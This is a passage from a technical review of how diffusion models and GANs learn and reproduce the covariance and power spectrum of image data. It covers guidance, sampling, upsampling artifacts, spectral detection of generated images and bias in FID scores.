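Wang and Pehlevan tested the law by pausing training at intervals, generating samples and measuring their variance along each principal component of the training data. They began with deep, fully connected networks trained on artificial Gaussian data. The time to learn a component was close to inversely proportional to its variance, even though the networks were nonlinear. In 256 dimensions the exponent was 1.08, compared with about 1 in the linear theory. In 512 dimensions it was 1.05 for components whose variance had to rise during training and 1.13 for those whose variance had to fall.

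The effect was weaker on 32×32-pixel photographs of faces. The exponents fell to 0.48 for rising components and 0.35 for falling ones, so a hundredfold difference in variance corresponds to a roughly ninefold or fivefold difference in learning time, respectively. Of the 3,072 components, 57 had to gain variance and 2,914 had to lose it; the researchers left out the rest, which started too close to their targets to time reliably. Unlike the linear model in the table, this network began with too much variance in nearly all the small components, and its early samples showed the rough outlines of faces under heavy noise. Whether an undertrained model has too much or too little variance in a component therefore depends on how the network starts.

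Most image diffusion models have used a *U-Net*, a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it. When Wang and Pehlevan trained one on the same faces, the ordering almost disappeared, and the exponent was about zero. All the components that needed more variance gained it together, and those that needed less lost it together somewhat later. Early samples contained small coherent patches instead of the outline of a face.

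Convolution alone doesn't explain this. A linear convolutional denoiser applies the same filter at every position. If the filter is as wide as the image, the inverse-variance law still holds, with spatial frequencies in place of principal components, although learning is much faster. Such a denoiser can only generate Gaussian images whose covariance is the same at every position. That covariance is nearly right for a varied set of photographs but wrong for centred portraits, where eyes and mouths appear in regular places.

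Wang and Pehlevan think the components probably emerge together because each weight in a small filter affects many spatial frequencies at once. Convolutional networks only 4 channels wide learned slowly and in order of variance, while those 128 channels wide learned almost all the components at once, whatever their depth. There is still no full theory of U-Net training.

Wang and Pehlevan suggest that the inverse-variance law could explain familiar errors of detail in diffusion images, such as malformed finger joints. Their own U-Net results make this less convincing, because the networks in which people noticed such errors were mostly wide and convolutional. The arrangement of fingers also depends on higher-order statistics, so a model could match the training variance in every component and still generate hands with six fingers.

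### The clone test for denoisers

Bardone and colleagues trained a U-Net to denoise greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Its average error on real images doesn't show which statistics it uses, so during training they also tested it on Gaussian clones of the data. One clone had the mean and covariance of the real images, while a simpler one had the same mean but the identity matrix as its covariance.

Any linear denoiser has the same average error on the photographs as on a clone with their mean and covariance, because its error depends only on those two statistics. A network that does better on the photographs must therefore be using something that the clone lacks. Equal errors are slightly weaker evidence that a network uses only the mean and covariance, because a nonlinear network could have equal errors by coincidence. But a coincidence is unlikely to last for hundreds of training steps, and the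 curves behaved the same at a fixed noise level as on average.

At the start of training, the U-Net did equally well on all three sets. Its error on the simpler clone then stopped improving, which means the network had begun to use the covariance. It denoised the photographs and the full clone equally well for about the first 1,000 steps, then did better on the photographs. Each step used 100 images, so this difference appeared after about 100,000 images, or two passes through the training set. The same order appeared on larger greyscale images from CelebA, though the curves were noisier. Refinetti and colleagues had found a similar order in image classifiers.

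The test concerns how the network treats noisy input images, not the images it generates. A U-Net that uses only means and covariances at step 1,000 may still generate samples with the wrong covariance, for instance because it hasn't yet learned the covariance accurately.

### Why the fourth cumulant takes more data

To explain this order, Bardone and colleagues analyse a much simpler denoiser, trained on their artificial data with two hidden directions, one with extra variance and one with a coin flip. The denoiser has a single unit with a weight vector w of length 1, and it learns a direction by turning w towards it. The *overlap* α between w and a hidden direction is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. A random w in d dimensions has an overlap of only about 1/√d.

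The extra variance along w in the denoiser's input is proportional to α², so the pull towards the first direction is proportional to its slope, 2α. The fourth cumulant along w is proportional to α⁴, so the pull towards the coin flip is proportional to 4α³. With d = 3,072 dimensions, α starts at about 0.018, so α³ is about 3,000 times smaller than α. The learning rate must also be much lower, or random variation between training images would swamp such a weak signal. The number of samples needed therefore rises from roughly d for the covariance to at least d³ for the fourth cumulant.

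The theorem applies only to this kind of gradient descent. Bardone and colleagues note that other algorithms can find the coin-flip direction with about d² samples. Neither figure fits their experiment well. A greyscale CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so d² is about a million and d³ about a billion, but the U-Net began to do better on photographs after 100,000 images. The comparison is rough because these scaling laws leave out constant factors, but the researchers also conclude that d² scaling wouldn't explain such a fast separation.

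They suggest that real images are easier because their pairwise and higher-order statistics are related. In the artificial data, this corresponds to a correlation between the coin flip and the random number that produces the extra variance. Slightly more than d samples are then enough to learn both directions, provided that w starts out leaning towards both or away from both. This is because the correlation adds a term proportional to uvᵀ + vuᵀ to the covariance matrix, where u is the direction with extra variance and v is the coin-flip direction. As w turns towards u, this term also pulls it towards v.

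Something similar is plausible in photographs, where one object can produce both a broad patch of colour and the sharp edges around it. But the covariance only helps the denoiser find the direction. It does not capture that the values along that direction come from a coin flip, which is higher-order information.

The simple denoiser also differs from a U-Net in how it trains. If its weight vector can change length, the weights shrink to zero with many common activation functions, and the denoiser learns nothing. Wide two-layer networks did not have this problem in the experiments. The theorem therefore gives a plausible reason for the order in which a U-Net learns statistics, but does not predict when it learns each one.

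### What a covariance match says about training progress

Diffusion models match the data covariance early in training. A U-Net can use the covariance before it gains anything from higher-order statistics, and a linear diffusion model matches the covariance perfectly but never learns higher-order statistics. So a match doesn't show that the model has learned edges, objects or anything else that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with the same covariance. A mismatch is more informative about training, especially along the largest principal components, because a denoiser should learn these among the first.

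How early in training the generated covariance matches the data covariance depends on how strictly we define a match. In a fully connected network, the large components may be accurate long before the small ones, so the Frobenius distance can become small well before every component matches. If the network learns higher-order statistics in the meantime, its samples may contain recognisable objects while their fine-scale variance is still wrong.

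### The covariance of finished samples

Ghane, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models*, measured the covariance of samples from a fully trained diffusion model. They generated 10,240 images of 64 × 64 pixels for each of 20 ImageNet classes. Within each class, the 1,000 largest eigenvalues roughly followed a power law, with exponents between 1 and 1.4. Each image has 12,288 coordinates, so with only 10,240 samples per class, at least 2,049 eigenvalues in each class had to be zero.

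These spectra resemble those of photographs, but the study doesn't compare them with the covariance of real ImageNet images, so it can't show whether the samples' covariance is right.

The paper's main experiment compares the generated samples with Gaussians fitted to them. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the generated images and on the fitted Gaussians, using 128 to 4,096 images per class, and the accuracy matched. The classifiers' error therefore depended almost entirely on the class means and covariances. Existing theorems don't explain this result because they assume that the variance is similar in every direction, which a power law rules out.

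The result reflects how linear classifiers work more than what the images are like. A linear classifier uses weighted sums of thousands of pixels, and such sums are often close to Gaussian even when the images contain clear objects. Gaussian behaviour isn't a sign of fidelity either. Ghane and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Loureiro and colleagues in which classifiers trained on GAN images closely matched those trained on Gaussians, while real CIFAR-10 images gave different results. One side experiment uses real photographs to test classifiers that rely on features from a pretrained network, but it doesn't compare the photographs' covariance with that of the generated samples either.

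### Too few sampling steps

Even a perfect denoiser gives samples with the wrong covariance if the sampler takes large steps. DDIM, a common deterministic sampler, moves in a straight line towards the current estimate of the clean image. When the noise level falls from σ to rσ, a linear denoiser multiplies each component by r + (1 − r)λ/(λ + σ²). The exact factor is √((λ + r²σ²)/(λ + σ²)), which is always larger, so every step removes too much variance.

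If each step multiplies the noise level by the same factor r, each component whose variance lies well between the lowest and highest noise variances keeps about √r of its variance after all the steps. Halving the noise at each step leaves 71 per cent of the variance and takes about 15 steps to go from a noise level of 80 to 0.002. Reducing it by a tenth at each step leaves 95 per cent but takes about 100 steps. More accurate samplers lose less variance.

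The loss occurs because each estimate of the clean image is an average over the images that could have produced the noisy one. Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, point out that these averages vary less than the data. For a linear denoiser, the averages have only a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the true variance in each component. A sampler that adds back the missing variation, with the right covariance for each noisy image, needs far fewer steps than DDIM. When Backour and colleagues instead added noise with the data's overall covariance to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, every quality measure got worse.

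### Guidance

Most text-to-image models also use *classifier-free guidance* to make images sharper and closer to the prompt. At each step, the network makes one estimate with the prompt or class label and one without it. The sampler then uses

estimate without label + s × (estimate with label − estimate without label),

where s is the *guidance scale*. A scale of 1 is ordinary sampling for that label, and the usual setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 7.5.

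Guidance changes the distribution that the model samples from. Jiang and Ma (2026) derive this distribution exactly for deterministic sampling in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*. It differs from the data distribution and from the product of powers of the conditional and unconditional densities that people often assume. There is therefore no reason to expect the covariance of guided samples to match the training covariance.

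We can calculate the effect for a single measurement in two equally common classes, with means +1 and −1 and a variance of 1 in each, so that the pooled variance is 2. Suppose the sampler uses the best linear denoiser for each class and for the pooled data, with very small steps:

| Guidance scale | Class means | Variance within each class | Pooled variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | ±1.62 | 0.5 | 3.13 |
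| 3 | ±2 | 0.25 | 4.25 |

At a scale of 3, the classes are twice as far apart and each has lost three-quarters of its variance, yet the pooled variance has more than doubled. Someone who checked only the pooled covariance might conclude that guidance had made the samples more varied, and would need a per-class comparison to see that images of the same class had become more alike. The usual assumption about the guided distribution would instead give means of ±1.5 and a variance of 0.5 within each class.

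The effect can be much smaller when the denoiser is nonlinear and can tell the classes apart. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, study two Gaussian classes with exact denoisers. In 2 dimensions, guidance pushed the class mean too far out and reduced the variance. In 200 dimensions, both effects nearly vanished. Once the noise is low enough to reveal the class, the labelled and unlabelled estimates agree, so guidance, which amplifies the difference between them, has no further effect. Variance at right angles to the line between the class means was correct in any number of dimensions.

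This result depends on the classes being well separated. In their model, the distance between the class means grows with the square root of the dimension, so the classes hardly overlap in 200 dimensions. Text prompts often describe overlapping sets of images, and the unlabelled estimate is usually less accurate than the labelled one.

In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) build this difference in accuracy into their model. The images for a given label form several Gaussian clusters, but the unlabelled estimate treats everything as one Gaussian. Guidance then has two opposing effects on the covariance. It multiplies each cluster's covariance and distance from the centre by the guidance scale, but it also concentrates the samples around the image the model would produce from a starting noise of exactly zero.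 With a single cluster, the effects on the covariance cancel and only the mean moves, while with several clusters the outcome depends on where they lie. The researchers report both effects in large image models.

Backour and colleagues find that guidance restores variance, which at first seems to be the opposite conclusion. They choose the guidance scale so that guided estimates made from noisy versions of real images have the same total variance as the data. This gives 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, close to the usual 7.5, and 4.14 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with the published 4.5. Across the models they tested, the rank correlation between calculated and published scales was 0.96.

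But their rule concerns the estimate at a single step, not the finished images. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a standard measure of how much of the real data the samples cover was best at a guidance scale of 1, which means no guidance. Backour and colleagues argue that diversity falls because a trained network makes similar errors on similar noisy images, and guidance amplifies these errors, pushing neighbouring samples in the same direction. They reproduced the effect on artificial data with a sampler that had the right covariance at every step. The samples collected in fewer clusters when nearby ones received similar random noise instead of independent noise.

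### Distilled models

*Distillation* trains a second model, the student, to generate images in a few steps instead of dozens. Students tend to produce less varied images than the original model. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) finds that most of this loss occurs in the first denoising step. Small trained corrections to that step recovered much of the diversity without changing the later steps, though some quality measures got worse. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the original model for the first step or steps and the student for the rest.

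Both papers measure diversity instead of covariance, but the linear denoiser suggests a possible link between the two. A component loses most of its variance in the steps where the noise variance is close to its own. The largest components, which describe the broad layout of light and colour, are therefore most likely to lose variance in the earliest steps. If distilled models behave similarly, their missing variance should be concentrated in the first few principal components, where even the Frobenius distance would detect it.

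Samples used to check what a diffusion model has learned should come from many small sampling steps without guidance. Repeating the covariance comparison with the usual settings then shows how much of any mismatch comes from the sampler.

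## The power spectrum as a covariance test

We can write any image as a sum of waves, each with its own spacing, direction, strength and position. The *power spectrum* of a set of images lists the average squared strength of each wave. If the statistics of the images do not depend on position, the power spectrum contains the same information as the covariance matrix in far fewer numbers. Researchers therefore often compare power spectra when images are too large for a full covariance matrix.

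### Why waves are the principal components

Take a row of N pixels and join its ends to make a ring. If position doesn't matter, the covariance between pixels j and k depends only on how far apart they are, so Cⱼₖ = c(j − k). Now multiply C by a wave that completes f cycles around the ring:

Σₖ c(j − k) exp(2πifk/N) = P(f) exp(2πifj/N), where P(f) = Σₘ c(m) exp(−2πifm/N).

Multiplying the covariance matrix by a wave of frequency f gives the same wave multiplied by P(f). Each wave is therefore a principal component, and P(f) is its variance. P(f) is also the average squared strength of wave f after subtracting the mean image. The inverse Fourier transform of P recovers c, which determines the whole covariance matrix.

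For example, suppose four pixels on a ring each have variance 1, neighbours have covariance 0.5 and opposite pixels have covariance 0. The variances for zero, one, two and three cycles are then 2, 1, 0 and 1. The zero means that the amount of the alternating light and dark pattern is the same in every image.

The same argument works in two dimensions. A 256 × 256 greyscale image has a covariance matrix with 2.1 billion distinct entries, but its power spectrum has only 65,536 values, about half of them repeats. Colour images also need the covariances between the red, green and blue waves at each frequency.

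Randono found that the waves in STL10 photographs are nearly uncorrelated. The main exceptions lie on a cross of horizontal and vertical frequencies. They arise because the Fourier transform treats opposite borders of the image as neighbours, so the jump in brightness between them looks like a sharp edge. Fading the image out towards its borders reduces this error but changes the statistics, so Randono excluded the affected frequencies instead.

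The power of natural images falls roughly as f^(−a), where f is the spatial frequency. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (Xiao, Yariv and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 2 to 3 for a. The number of waves with frequency below f grows as f², so the covariance eigenvalues, ranked from largest to smallest, fall roughly as k^(−a/2), where k is the rank.

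### What the usual curve leaves out

Most studies reduce the power spectrum to a curve by averaging over all waves of the same frequency, whatever their direction. Some then fit a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes and report only its slope. Each step discards information:

| Step | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Keep only the power of each wave | Covariances between different waves |
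| Convert to greyscale | Colour, including covariances between channels |
| Average over directions | Differences between horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail |
| Fit a slope | Peaks and bends in the curve |

Averaging the power spectrum over directions can hide a regular pattern. In a 256 × 256 image, about 400 waves have a frequency of 64 cycles per frame. If a stripe defect multiplies the power of one wave and its mirror image by 100, the average for that frequency rises by only 50 per cent. *Qwen-Image-HD* (2026) instead looks in small windows for narrow peaks that stand out from neighbouring frequencies. This detects repetitive stripes without real images for comparison.

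### Scrambling the phases

The power spectrum also omits the *phase* of each wave, meaning the position of its crests. *Phase randomisation* replaces the phases in an image with random ones and leaves the strengths unchanged. The new image has exactly the same power spectrum, but its objects disappear.

An image's appearance depends on the phases of its waves as well as their strengths. For example, a white dot on a black background consists of equally strong waves whose crests coincide at one point. With the same strengths but random phases, the crests no longer coincide and the picture turns into static. Edges in photographs also depend on many waves lining up. Alan Oppenheim and Jae Lim drew attention to the importance of phase in 1981. If we combine the wave strengths of one photograph with the phases of another, the result looks like the second photograph.

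For images whose statistics don't depend on position, phase randomisation also leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. A generator that produced only phase-randomised photographs would therefore pass the full covariance test. Its samples would not be an exact Gaussian clone, because each keeps the contrast of its original, and variation in contrast between images is a higher-order statistic.

Phase randomisation changes the covariance matrix of aligned images, such as centred faces. The eyes and mouth always appear in about the same places, so the waves that form them vary together, and randomising the phases removes these covariances.

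We can see this with four pixels on a ring. In every image the first pixel is +2 or −2 with equal probability and the other three are 0, so the first pixel has variance 4 and the others have variance 0. Phase randomisation gives all four pixels variance 1. It leaves the power spectrum unchanged, but the Frobenius distance between the original and new covariance matrices is 87 per cent of the norm of the original. Phase-randomised CelebA faces therefore differ from CelebA in covariance as well as in higher-order statistics.

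A match in the power spectrum is thus weaker evidence than a match in covariance. If a generator produced perfect faces but shifted each one by a random amount, wrapping it around the edges of the frame, its samples would still match the power spectrum of the training data exactly. Their covariance matrix would differ from that of the training data because the faces would be in the wrong places.

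### How upsampling creates false detail

Most image generators start from a small grid and double its size several times. One common method, the *transposed convolution*, inserts zeros between existing pixels and then applies a learned filter. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (Durall, Keuper and Keuper, 2020) shows that inserting zeros repeats the spectrum, so every low-frequency wave gains a high-frequency copy.

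The simplest case is a row of pixels with a constant brightness of 0.8. Inserting a zero after each pixel gives 0.8, 0, 0.8, 0 and so on, which is a constant 0.4 plus an alternation of ±0.4. This alternation is the finest pattern a row of pixels can contain, and it is now as strong as the constant part.

Other waves gain copies in the same way. After doubling, a wave that repeats every 16 pixels has an equally strong copy at seven times its frequency. If natural power falls as 1/f², there should be only 1/49 as much power there. A filter can weaken the copy. For instance, the weights ½, 1, ½ replace each zero with the average of its neighbours, which is ordinary linear interpolation. But this leaves too little power:

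| Method | Power at the copy of a 16-pixel wave | Power at the copy of an 8-pixel wave |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros inserted, no filter | 49 times the natural level | 9 times the natural level |
| Linear interpolation | 8% of the natural level | 26% of the natural level |

A symmetric filter with three weights can't solve both problems. To keep flat areas flat, its middle weight must be twice each outer weight, which makes it the interpolation filter. If we instead choose the weights to give the copy of the 16-pixel wave its natural power, a flat area with brightness 0.5 alternates between about 0.55 and 0.45.

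A longer filter has more weights to adjust. A real generator also combines many channels, so it can add detail that a single filter can't. The calculation explains why errors tend to appear at high frequencies but doesn't show that they are unavoidable.

### The dispute over GAN spectra

Durall and colleagues tested upsampling with a small network that halved the size of an image and then upsampled it to reconstruct the original. Transposed convolutions produced too much high-frequency power, and interpolation too little. Adding a penalty for errors in the power spectrum didn't help when only one 3 × 3 filter layer followed the upsampling, but it greatly reduced the error when there were three 5 × 5 layers.

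The researchers also trained four kinds of GAN on CelebA, all with transposed convolutions, and found large errors at high frequencies. A simple classifier given only the radial curve of each image separated real from generated faces with 100 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was 85 per cent on frames from manipulated videos.

In *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019) examined the top quarter of the frequency range in larger face images, 1,024 pixels on a side, from five generators. In real photographs, the average magnitude of the waves at first fell roughly as the inverse fourth power of frequency. The decay exponent was below 1 for every generator except StyleGAN2, whose spectrum also flattened, but closer to the end of the range.

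These curves average the magnitudes of the waves, not their squares, so they are not strictly a covariance test. Two sets of images with the same average power can have different average magnitudes.

A classifier with two inputs, the level and decay rate of each image's curve, was 99.2 per cent accurate. Moderate JPEG compression, at quality 85, reduced its accuracy to 83.9 per cent. For uncompressed 256 × 256 pixel images, accuracy was 88.8 per cent, but this figure is harder to interpret because the real images were all cats and some of the generated ones were human faces.

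Both papers presented the errors as a general failing of deep generators. Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung challenged this in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2021) by changing only the last upsampling step in three kinds of GAN. Every version that inserted zeros had the high-frequency error. Judging by eye from the curves, 22 of the 24 versions that used interpolation avoided it. Image quality was similar. In a larger GAN that alters existing faces, one form of interpolation removed the error and another did not.

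Chandrasegaran and colleagues also noticed that the code for Durall's penalty included interpolation and three 5 × 5 layers at the end of the generator. Those changes were enough to correct the spectrum without the penalty. This is strong evidence that the large errors in the early GANs came from one replaceable component.

Their detection results are less conclusive. They trained the Dzanic classifier on images from the original versions of the three main GANs. With CelebA as the training data, it recognised less than 1 per cent of the images from the interpolation versions as fake. For the GAN that alters faces, the classifier still detected 52 per cent of the images from the interpolation version that kept the error. These results show that the detector doesn't transfer to images without the error, but a detector trained on those images might have found another difference.

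Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, did find differences in a GAN that uses interpolation throughout. They trained a spectral classifier on StyleGAN2 images, then fine-tuned StyleGAN2 with an additional discriminator that saw only the radial curve:

| Training images | Classifier accuracy, before → after | FID, before → after (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
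| Cats | 92% → 80% | 6.5 → 8.4 |
| Dogs | 92% → 66% | 7.4 → 12.1 |
| Faces | 99% → 94% | 2.8 → 3.1 |

An accuracy of 50 per cent is chance for this classifier. The extra discriminator brought the spectra closer to the real ones, but FID got worse in every case. In a smaller experiment that adjusted the pixels of an image directly, discriminators of this kind often improved the spectrum without making the picture more accurate, as we would expect from a test that ignores phase and direction.

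Schwarz and colleagues also investigated why an ordinary discriminator leaves these errors uncorrected. They made artificial images with two equally strong frequency bands, one low and one high. The discriminator helped to correct both bands at about the same speed, but was less effective at the frequencies between them, where there was little power. The difficulty therefore came from low power rather than high frequency. The two are easy to confuse because photographs have little power at high frequencies. Linear diffusion models learn low-variance components slowly for a similar reason.

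The StyleGAN2 error, a peak at the highest frequencies, was prominent when Schwarz and colleagues averaged power over images and then took the logarithm, but not when they averaged the logarithms. Only the first method measures covariance. The difference between the results suggests that a minority of images had very strong peaks.

### Diffusion models and current generators

In recent measurements, images from diffusion models often have too little fine detail. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, fitted the exponent a to 30,000 images from each of several text-to-image models, including DeCo, which generates pixels directly, and SANA and PixArt-α, which are *latent diffusion* models. Latent diffusion models generate a compressed version of the image and use an autoencoder's decoder to turn it into pixels.

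| Images | Exponent |
|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 2.19 |
| Real images passed through PixArt-α's autoencoder | 2.48 |
| SANA | 2.54 |
| DeCo | 2.59 |
| PixArt-α | 2.72 |
| DeCo after adversarial training | 2.24 |

A higher exponent means power falls faster with frequency. For every tenfold increase in frequency, DeCo's power falls by an extra factor of 2.5 compared with the photographs. The autoencoder alone accounts for slightly more than half of the gap between PixArt-α and the photographs, but DeCo has no autoencoder and still produces too little detail.

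Lin and colleagues did not fine-tune the models on COCO, a standard photograph collection, so some of the gap could reflect a difference between COCO and the fine-tuning images. Adversarial training, which used a discriminator to compare DeCo's output with the fine-tuning images, moved the exponent most of the way to the COCO value. The fine-tuning images therefore probably had more fine detail than DeCo's original output, which makes it less likely that the difference between the collections explains the whole gap.

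Adversarial training also improved DeCo's FID from 33.3 to 28.6. Lin and colleagues applied an ordinary sharpening filter to the original output, tuned to match the high-frequency spectrum produced by adversarial training. The best FID with the filter was 32.3, so most of the improvement from adversarial training came from something other than the average amount of fine detail.

Other studies also found that the autoencoder matters. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) passed real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, without any diffusion, and found the same spectral trace as in images edited by the full model. *SPAE* (2026) compared the spectra of compressed images generated by a diffusion model with those of compressed real photographs, before decoding. The spectra were almost the same for a VAE, but for an autoencoder with a higher-dimensional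 code, the generated compressed images had too little power from the middle frequencies upwards.

The sampling procedure also contributes to the gap between real and generated spectra. *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025) found that this gap grew with frequency and shrank with more sampling steps. Ahn, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correction Training for Diffusion Models*, trained a second network to correct the estimate of the clean image at each step. Repeated corrections made the images sharper and more coherent and improved FID, but the samples covered less of the variety in real images.

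*CSFlow* (2026) reduced the spectral error of a related model at every frequency by changing the weights on different frequencies. The improvement was largest for patterns that repeat every 8 to 32 pixels. The paper links weak power at middle and high frequencies to the cartoonish look of some generated images.

Some generators produce images with too much high-frequency power. *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026) tested models that draw scientific figures, including Nanobanana Pro, and found that figures from every model had more high-frequency power than real ones. The paper suggests that the generated figures lack the effects of printing and scanning. Scanner blur would explain the difference, since it removes high-frequency power from the real figures, but scanner noise and paper texture would add it. For photographs, *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) cites earlier work by Corvi and colleagues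 that found a shift towards high frequencies in diffusion images.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, also found that some generators have too much high-frequency power and others too little. The generated images shared a small rise at the very end of the spectrum, where the curve for real images keeps falling. This rise appeared in images from GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models, and in real images that had passed through VAEs, even when the last upsampling step inserted no zeros.

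Li and colleagues attribute the rise to the nonlinear functions between a network's layers. Squaring a wave, for example, produces a wave with twice the frequency, and repeated nonlinear steps can push power towards the top of the range. When they passed real images through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, power rose by about 38 per cent between its lowest point, near the end of the spectrum, and the highest frequency. The rise disappeared when they removed the nonlinear functions and shrank by more than half when they replaced the trained weights with random ones.

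These experiments show that both the nonlinear functions and the training matter. They are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because removing the nonlinear functions from a trained network disrupts everything else it does.

### Why invisible differences are detectable

An error can be too faint to see and still be easy to measure, because a large image contains many waves. In a greyscale image 1,024 pixels on a side, the top quarter of the frequency range that Dzanic and colleagues used contains about 150,000 independent values. Suppose these values together hold 0.01 per cent of the image's variance, and the standard deviation of a pixel is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They then change a typical pixel by 0.0025, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level scale.

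Suppose that a generator gives all these waves 10 per cent too much power. Nobody would see the difference. But if the real images were Gaussian and all had the same power spectrum, the average power in the band would have a sampling error of only about 0.4 per cent in a single image, so a classifier could separate real from generated images almost perfectly. The Gaussian KL divergence for one image would be about 360, even though the Frobenius distance would be negligible.

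Real photographs are harder to classify because their sharpness varies. A blurred photograph may have much less fine detail than a sharp one, so a 10 per cent difference in power is weak evidence of where an image came from. The shape of the curve can be more informative, which is why Li and colleagues look for a rise at the end and *SlopeGuard* (2026) uses the slope to guide its detector.

If the real images are JPEG files and the generated ones are not, a spectral classifier may reach high accuracy by detecting the compression rather than a fault in the generator. For a fair test, both sets need the same resizing and compression, and the real images should come from the generator's training collection. Compression also removes some of the generator's errors. In the tests by Dzanic and colleagues, it made images from several GANs much harder to detect, but the rise that Li and colleagues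 describe was still visible at JPEG quality 60.

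## Covariance in a learned feature space: the Fréchet inception distance

Replacing the pixels with nonlinear functions of them, called *features*, can make a covariance test more informative. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses 2,048 features from a neural network that classifies photographs.

### What a squared pixel adds

The two coin flips, the same points rotated by 45 degrees and the standard Gaussian all have the same mean and covariance, but the variance of the squared first coordinate, x₁², differs. For the coin flips, x₁² is always 1, so its variance is 0. For the rotated points, x₁² is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its variance is 1. For the Gaussian, its variance is 2.

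This works because the variance of x₁² is E[x₁⁴] − (E[x₁²])², which contains the fourth moment of x₁. A second-order statistic of the feature is a fourth-order statistic of the pixel. Covariances between features also carry new information:

| Distribution | Variance of x₁² | Covariance of x₁² and x₂² | Mean of max(0, x₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coin flips | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The same points turned 45° | 1 | −1 | 0.35 |
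| Standard Gaussian | 2 | 0 | 0.40 |

The features have to be nonlinear. If we multiply the pixels by a matrix W, the new covariance is WCWᵀ, which we can compute from the pixel covariance C.

Squaring can also fail to separate two distributions. Forré's three-valued variable has the same first five moments as the Gaussian, so its square has the same mean and variance as the Gaussian's. The *rectifier* in the last column does separate them, with a mean of 0.29 for Forré's variable and 0.40 for the Gaussian. A rectifier isn't a polynomial, so its average doesn't depend only on moments up to some fixed order. Image classifiers consist largely of rectifiers and linear layers, so the covariance of their features can reflect outlines and objects that pixel covariance misses.

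As with pixels, a covariance mismatch is stronger evidence that the generated and training distributions differ than a match is that they are the same. Feature space adds another reason for this, because the network's features may not capture whatever distinguishes the two sets.

### From images to a score

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to evaluate GANs. They started from the fact that two distributions are equal if every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. Their family was the polynomials of a network's features, and for practical reasons they stopped at the mean and covariance. The calculation has four steps:

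1. Pass each training image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Near its end, the network produces 2,048 maps of 8 × 8 values.
2. Average each map over its 64 positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers per image.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of these numbers over the training images, and again over 50,000 generated images.
4. Put the two means and covariance matrices into the formula for the squared Fréchet distance.

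A lower FID is better. Heusel and colleagues tested FID on CelebA faces by adding noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls or black and white specks, or by replacing some of the faces with ImageNet photographs. FID rose steadily with the severity of each fault. When converted to a distance, the Inception score, an earlier measure that doesn't use real images, fluctuated, stayed flat or fell in the same tests. But each test adds one obvious fault to real photographs, and such a fault is easier to detect than the difference between two good generators with different faults.

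FID can also disagree with pixel covariance, as it did when it ranked the Fashion-MNIST VAE above the fitted Gaussian.

### Bias from finite samples

The feature covariance matrix has 2.1 million distinct entries, so it takes many images to estimate. Errors in the estimate don't average out in the score, because the Fréchet distance can't be negative. Even a perfect generator therefore gets a positive score with a finite sample.

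We can calculate the size of this bias for Gaussian features with equal variances. If the generator is perfect and the real statistics are exact, a second-order expansion of the Fréchet formula shows that errors in the generated covariance add about

(d + 1) / (4n)

of the total feature variance, where d is the number of features and n the number of generated images. For 2,048 features this is 1 per cent with 50,000 images and 5 per cent with 10,000. Unequal variances reduce the bias.

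The bias also depends on the generator. In the same calculation, a generator with half the correct standard deviation in every direction has half the bias. Using a small sample therefore biases the comparison towards generators with too little variety.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, measured this effect in several GANs. FID was close to linear in 1/n, but the slope varied greatly between models. For one pair of GANs they trained with the same architecture, the number of images determined which had the better FID.

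Chong and Forsyth suggest extrapolating FID to an infinite sample. From a pool of 50,000 images, they compute FID at 15 sample sizes of at least 5,000, fit a line against 1/n and take its value at 1/n = 0. The same method accurately predicted the FID for 100,000 images. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) points out that they didn't prove how many images the extrapolation needs.

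Small samples can make FID misleading. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compared CIFAR-10's training images with its test images. Both sets are real, yet with 10,000 images the FID was about 8.1 and still falling as the sample grew. The paper also proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists. Chong and Forsyth conclude that people should never compare generators at a fixed sample size. This is good advice when scores are close, but a difference in bias can't reverse a gap that is larger than the biases.

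The FID also depends on how images are resized, which varies between programs. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes work by Parmar and colleagues in which different resizing choices produced vastly different scores. FIDs from two papers are comparable only if both used the same image processing, sample size and reference images.

### Features that are not Gaussian

The Fréchet formula is exact for Gaussians, but Inception features are far from Gaussian. They come from rectifiers, so they are never negative. *TREND* (2021) found an average kurtosis of 28.6 after excluding the cut-off at zero, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

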